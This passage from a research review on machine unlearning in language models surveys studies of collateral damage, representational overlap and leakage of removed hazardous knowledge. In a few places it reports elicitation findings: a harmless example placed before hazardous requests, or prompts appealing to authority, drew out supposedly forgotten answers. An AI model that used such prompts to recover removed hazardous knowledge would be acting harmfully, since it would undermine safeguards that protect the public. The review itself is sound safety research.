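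Ronchetti first asked whether this leaves any room for unlearning. In the inputs to the attention output matrices of the last quarter of the layers, 8% of the dimensions held 95% of the squared size of the activations for 100 harmless requests. This share depends strongly on where it is measured and how much must be protected. In the residual stream, protecting 99% for 500 requests took 59% of the dimensions. He concludes that there is enough room, but the number of free dimensions cannot establish that, because unlearning depends on how much of the hazardous activations lies in them. Hazardous requests that closely resemble the harmless ones may have little there.

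He then trained four models with gradient ascent on hacking-related text, restricting the updates to the free dimensions. The table shows percentages before and after this training.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Cybersecurity questions correct | MMLU questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
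| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

In Qwen, the method sharply reduced harmful answers but removed almost none of the knowledge that the multiple-choice questions test. Ronchetti suggests that training made hazardous continuations less likely, so the model fell back on its existing tendency to refuse. SmolLM3 had almost no such tendency, and its refusals did not increase. Only Granite lost much of the hazardous knowledge, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 20 points. In all his settings, including a version that edits the weights by formula, general accuracy fell whenever accuracy on hazardous questions fell substantially.

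All four models still complied with at least 99.8% of the harmless matched requests after this training. But the compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it could miss a loss of legitimate expertise. Granite complied with nearly all of these requests despite its much lower MMLU score.

The projection also made the unlearning less secure. When Ronchetti placed one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request, the Qwen model trained with projection answered 15.8% of the hazardous requests, while one trained without projection answered none. He attributes the difference to projection preserving the model's processing of the harmless example, which unrestricted training damaged.

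There is little evidence on whether further training can restore the forgotten knowledge. Belieni and colleagues did not test this, and Ronchetti tested it only after an accuracy drop of about one point.

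## How overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge causes damage

Projection methods protect retained knowledge by restricting the update, and they remove less of the targeted knowledge when the two overlap. If the overlap causes the damage, a model that keeps the two further apart should lose less retained knowledge under the same unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained such models to test this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

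In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) chose sets of 3,000 images for image classifiers to forget. The representations of these images had low, medium or high overlap with those of the remaining images. Every unlearning method they tested did worse at high overlap than at low overlap. But the sets also differed in which images the model had to forget, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap.

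### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, which the unlearning methods never trained on, and all other articles were the retain set.

The separation came from Selective Gradient Masking, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced as a training method for removing knowledge. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. Biology articles update only the reserved weights. For a random 10% of the other articles, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model.

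Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept them and used masking only to separate biology from everything else. They applied masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each model's training steps and used ordinary training before that.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA raises the loss on biology, mostly on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text. WDR trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models at equal forgetting, the researchers measured each model's damage when its loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

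With WGA and RMU, the loss on retained knowledge rose about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With WDR, it rose only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did very little damage, about a hundredth of WDR's, so its fourfold difference is between small amounts.

Damage to the adjacent articles followed the same order with WGA and WDR. It again differed by a factor of about four with WGA, but the differences with WDR were small. There was no clear order with RMU.

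The model with 20% masking broke the pattern. Biology was hardly more separate in it than in the ordinary model, yet RMU damaged it about as little as the most separated models. This could be chance, because the researchers trained only one model at each masking level. They repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds, but the resulting error ranges don't include differences between training runs.

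### What else the training may have changed

The experiment improves on earlier work by holding the data and the unlearning methods fixed. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it still does not isolate the effect of entanglement, because masking may also alter other properties of the model.

At least two other changes could matter. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, and the researchers treat the location of knowledge as separate from entanglement. Masking also trains the model to process other text with those weights switched off. An unlearning method that mainly disrupted those weights would then do little harm to retained knowledge, even if the representations overlapped as much as before. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training reduces damage. It is plausible that reduced overlap is the reason, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

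The link to the angles in earlier sections is looser still. For each text, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1, then compared the cloud of biology points with the cloud of other points. One of their three metrics, the Variance Entanglement Score, comes from Zhao and colleagues:

(s_R + s_F) / (½(|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_F − μ|²))

Here s_R and s_F are the mean squared distances of retained and forgotten points from their own centres, μ_R and μ_F are those centres, and μ is the centre of all the points. The score is low when the points in each set are close together and the two sets are far apart. The other two metrics also measure how much the two distributions differ.

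None of these measures the angle between concept directions. Suppose two equally large clouds have orthogonal centres of length 1 and a spread of 0.01 each. Their score is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the centres are instead a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) from the running example, which have a cosine of 0.6, a spread of 0.004 each gives the same score, 0.008/0.2 = 0.04. But an edit along one centre's direction would change the reading along the other only in the second case.

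### Why the nearest examples suffer most

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) derive the role of the angle in simple models. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data, so changes that retraining would also cause do not count as damage. They call the remaining damage, which is concentrated near the forget set, localized collateral forgetting.

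In the simplest case, linear regression, the model predicts θ·x for an input x. Gradient ascent on one forgotten example x_f, with prediction error e, adds 2ηe x_f to the weights θ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a retained example x_q therefore changes by 2ηe(x_q·x_f). Steering uses the same algebra but adds the vector to the activation instead of the weights.

After T steps, the expected squared error on x_q exceeds that of the retrained model by about

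σ² (x_q·x_f)² ((1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1)² / |x_f|⁴

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The remaining terms shrink as the number of training examples grows.

Suppose all examples have length 1, σ² = 1 and η = 0.5. Each step then doubles the error on the forgotten example, so two steps multiply it by 4 and the last factor in the formula is (4 − 1)² = 9. If a retained example has a cosine of 0.6 to the forgotten one, its squared error rises by 0.36 × 9 = 3.24. At a cosine of 0.1 the rise is 0.09, and at a right angle the leading term is zero. Because the inner product is squared, a cosine of −0.6 raises the error as much as 0.6.

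With several forgotten examples, the relevant quantity is the projection of x_q onto their span. Dolgova and Stich prove this for logistic regression, with unlearning that trains on random labels for the forgotten examples. Without weight decay, and with at least as many dimensions as examples, the change in the score of x_q is

α·(changes in the scores of the forgotten examples), where α = (X_F X_Fᵀ)⁻¹ X_F x_q

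The rows of X_F are the forgotten examples, and the entries of α are the weights that combine them into the projection of x_q.

Let the forgotten examples be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the retained one (0, 0.6, 0.8). The retained example's projection onto the span of the forgotten ones is (0, 0.6, 0), with coefficients α = (−0.45, 0.75). If unlearning lowers both forgotten scores by 2, the retained score changes by 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. The retained example is orthogonal to the first forgotten one, but changing the first one's score still affects the retained score because the two forgotten examples overlap. The retained score is guaranteed to stay the same, however the forgotten scores change, only if the retained example is orthogonal to the whole span.

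Further training on the retain set does not fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in the limit of vanishing weight decay, this training can make the model agree again with a retrained model on every retained training example. The model's output on a new example can still be wrong if part of that example lies along the forgotten ones, and checking only the retain set would miss this error.

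### Tests in image classifiers and language models

The experiments in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* use image classifiers. In the main experiment, a network trained on 100 kinds of object had to forget half of its training pictures of couches. The table gives accuracy in percent. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the network had never been trained on the forgotten examples.

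| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by about one point over all retained images and by 33 points on the retained couches. These couches have the same label as the forgotten ones as well as similar representations, so some of the loss may come from suppressing the answer "couch". A test on handwritten digits avoids this problem. After the researchers deleted the nines, accuracy fell more on digits whose representations were closer to those of the nines.

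Dolgova and Stich's remedy is a local teacher, a small network trained on the retained images nearest to the forget set. They use its predictions as the new labels for the forgotten images. After unlearning with this teacher, the model classified 53.4% of the forgotten couches correctly, which is closer to the retrained model's 47.4% than the 20.0% obtained with a teacher trained on random retained images.

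Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same pattern in language models. Performance fell more on retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. Training more often on the nearest retained examples, instead of sampling uniformly, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's retention score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. This shows that focusing training on the nearest examples helps retention, but not that overlap caused their losses.

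### How far the damage spreads

*TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, reported an early sign of this pattern. As a model forgot some of the invented authors, its answers about the others got worse quickly, and its answers about real authors got worse more slowly.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in much finer steps. For each of 584 topics from the hazardous biology questions, they ranked about 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity to the topic and wrote questions about them, 352,961 in total. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other influenza viruses, those around rank 100 cover more distant viruses, and those beyond rank 500 are unrelated. All eight unlearning methods they tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced accuracy most near the target. With some methods, accuracy recovered smoothly with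 distance, while with others, such as plain gradient difference, it remained well below the original level at every distance.

Distance only partly explains the results. Accuracy was much lower on the original hazardous questions than on new questions about their closest neighbours, so the methods partly suppressed answers to those particular questions rather than the knowledge behind them. A method can therefore damage unrelated knowledge and still leave much of the target topic intact.

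Overall scores also miss failures that depend on the wording of a prompt. According to *RA$^2$* (2026), a model can answer ordinary questions well after unlearning but become unreliable when a harmless question mentions something close to the forgotten topic. To address such failures, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) uses a second stage of training to repair performance on the retained examples most correlated with the forget set.

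### Predicting the damage in advance

If damage follows similarity, it should be predictable before unlearning. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from ten Wikipedia topics and unlearned each set separately in a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama, gradient ascent raised perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. In a multiple-choice test of the same models, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Accuracy fell only 0.7 points more on other passages about the same topic than on other topics, so much of the damage from plain gradient ascent was not limited to the forgotten topic.

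To predict the damage, Su and colleagues divided the log of the perplexity increase on an evaluation set by the log of the increase on the forget set. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The averages above correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

The predictor used 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the centres of the two sets, and did not require an already unlearned model. On a topic excluded from its training data, the best of three regression methods explained 58–89% of the variance, depending on the model and the unlearning method. This range overstates the predictor's accuracy because the best regression method was chosen after the results were known. For gradient ascent in Qwen, the three methods explained 75%, 50% and 26%.

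The paper's figures conflict, so it is unclear how well the predictor ranks risks. For one unlearning method in Llama, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.59 in one place and at least 0.86 in another, both from tests that left out one topic at a time.

The strongest single feature was the distance between the two centres, which was computed with a separate text-embedding model, not from the activations of the model being edited. The predictor therefore shows that similar texts are damaged together, which is useful for choosing a forget set, but it cannot show that overlapping directions inside the model cause the damage.

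### Entanglement and what leaks afterwards

Overlap may also affect whether the forgotten knowledge really disappears. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with their framework SKEB, using facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. They linked people, places and events that occur together in the source texts, and scored each prompt by

the sum, over the entities it names, of (times named) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity)

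A prompt that names a central character once and a minor one two steps away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

In four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, prompts with higher scores produced more correct answers before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning by training the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty on changes to retained outputs, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

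They call this relationship causal because they also rewrote prompts to change the score while keeping the question the same. Raising the score increased the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% under the first method and reduced it from 13% to 4% under the second. Lowering the score had the opposite effects.

But this intervention changes the prompt, not the model's representations. Naming more characters gives the model more clues, which could explain the gain under the first method. It also makes the prompt more like the text on which gradient ascent penalised the model, which could explain the loss under gradient ascent. In another of their results, the opposite happened after gradient ascent: prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, yet they drew out 5 to 17 percentage points more correct answers than the original prompts in all eight combinations.

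### From small models to large ones

Damage still decays with distance in larger models. Rinberg and colleagues found that the same unlearning method produced nearly identical curves in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, although ELM was the only method they tested in all four model families. They conclude that the curve depends more on the method than on the model.

In the graded-separation experiment, by contrast, damage from one method varied fourfold between models. The two results are compatible if ordinary training on similar text produces similar overlap, and large differences in overlap appear only when someone trains for them.

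The causal evidence comes only from experiments at 254 million parameters. Selective Gradient Masking may work better at larger scale, since Shilov and colleagues found that less unlabelled forget-set knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) used a related method to confine knowledge of virology to chosen units in a model with 700 million parameters. After the researchers removed that knowledge and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general web text. These results suggest that developers could separate knowledge in larger models, but they do not measure how much this would reduce the damage from later unlearning.

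The factor of four could shrink or grow with scale. Words became more orthogonal as the networks of Prieto and colleagues grew, so a large model may already have less avoidable overlap. The choice of subject could matter even more. Most Wikipedia articles require little knowledge of biology, but no arrangement of the representations would make it possible to delete a dual-use fact for one use and keep it for the other.
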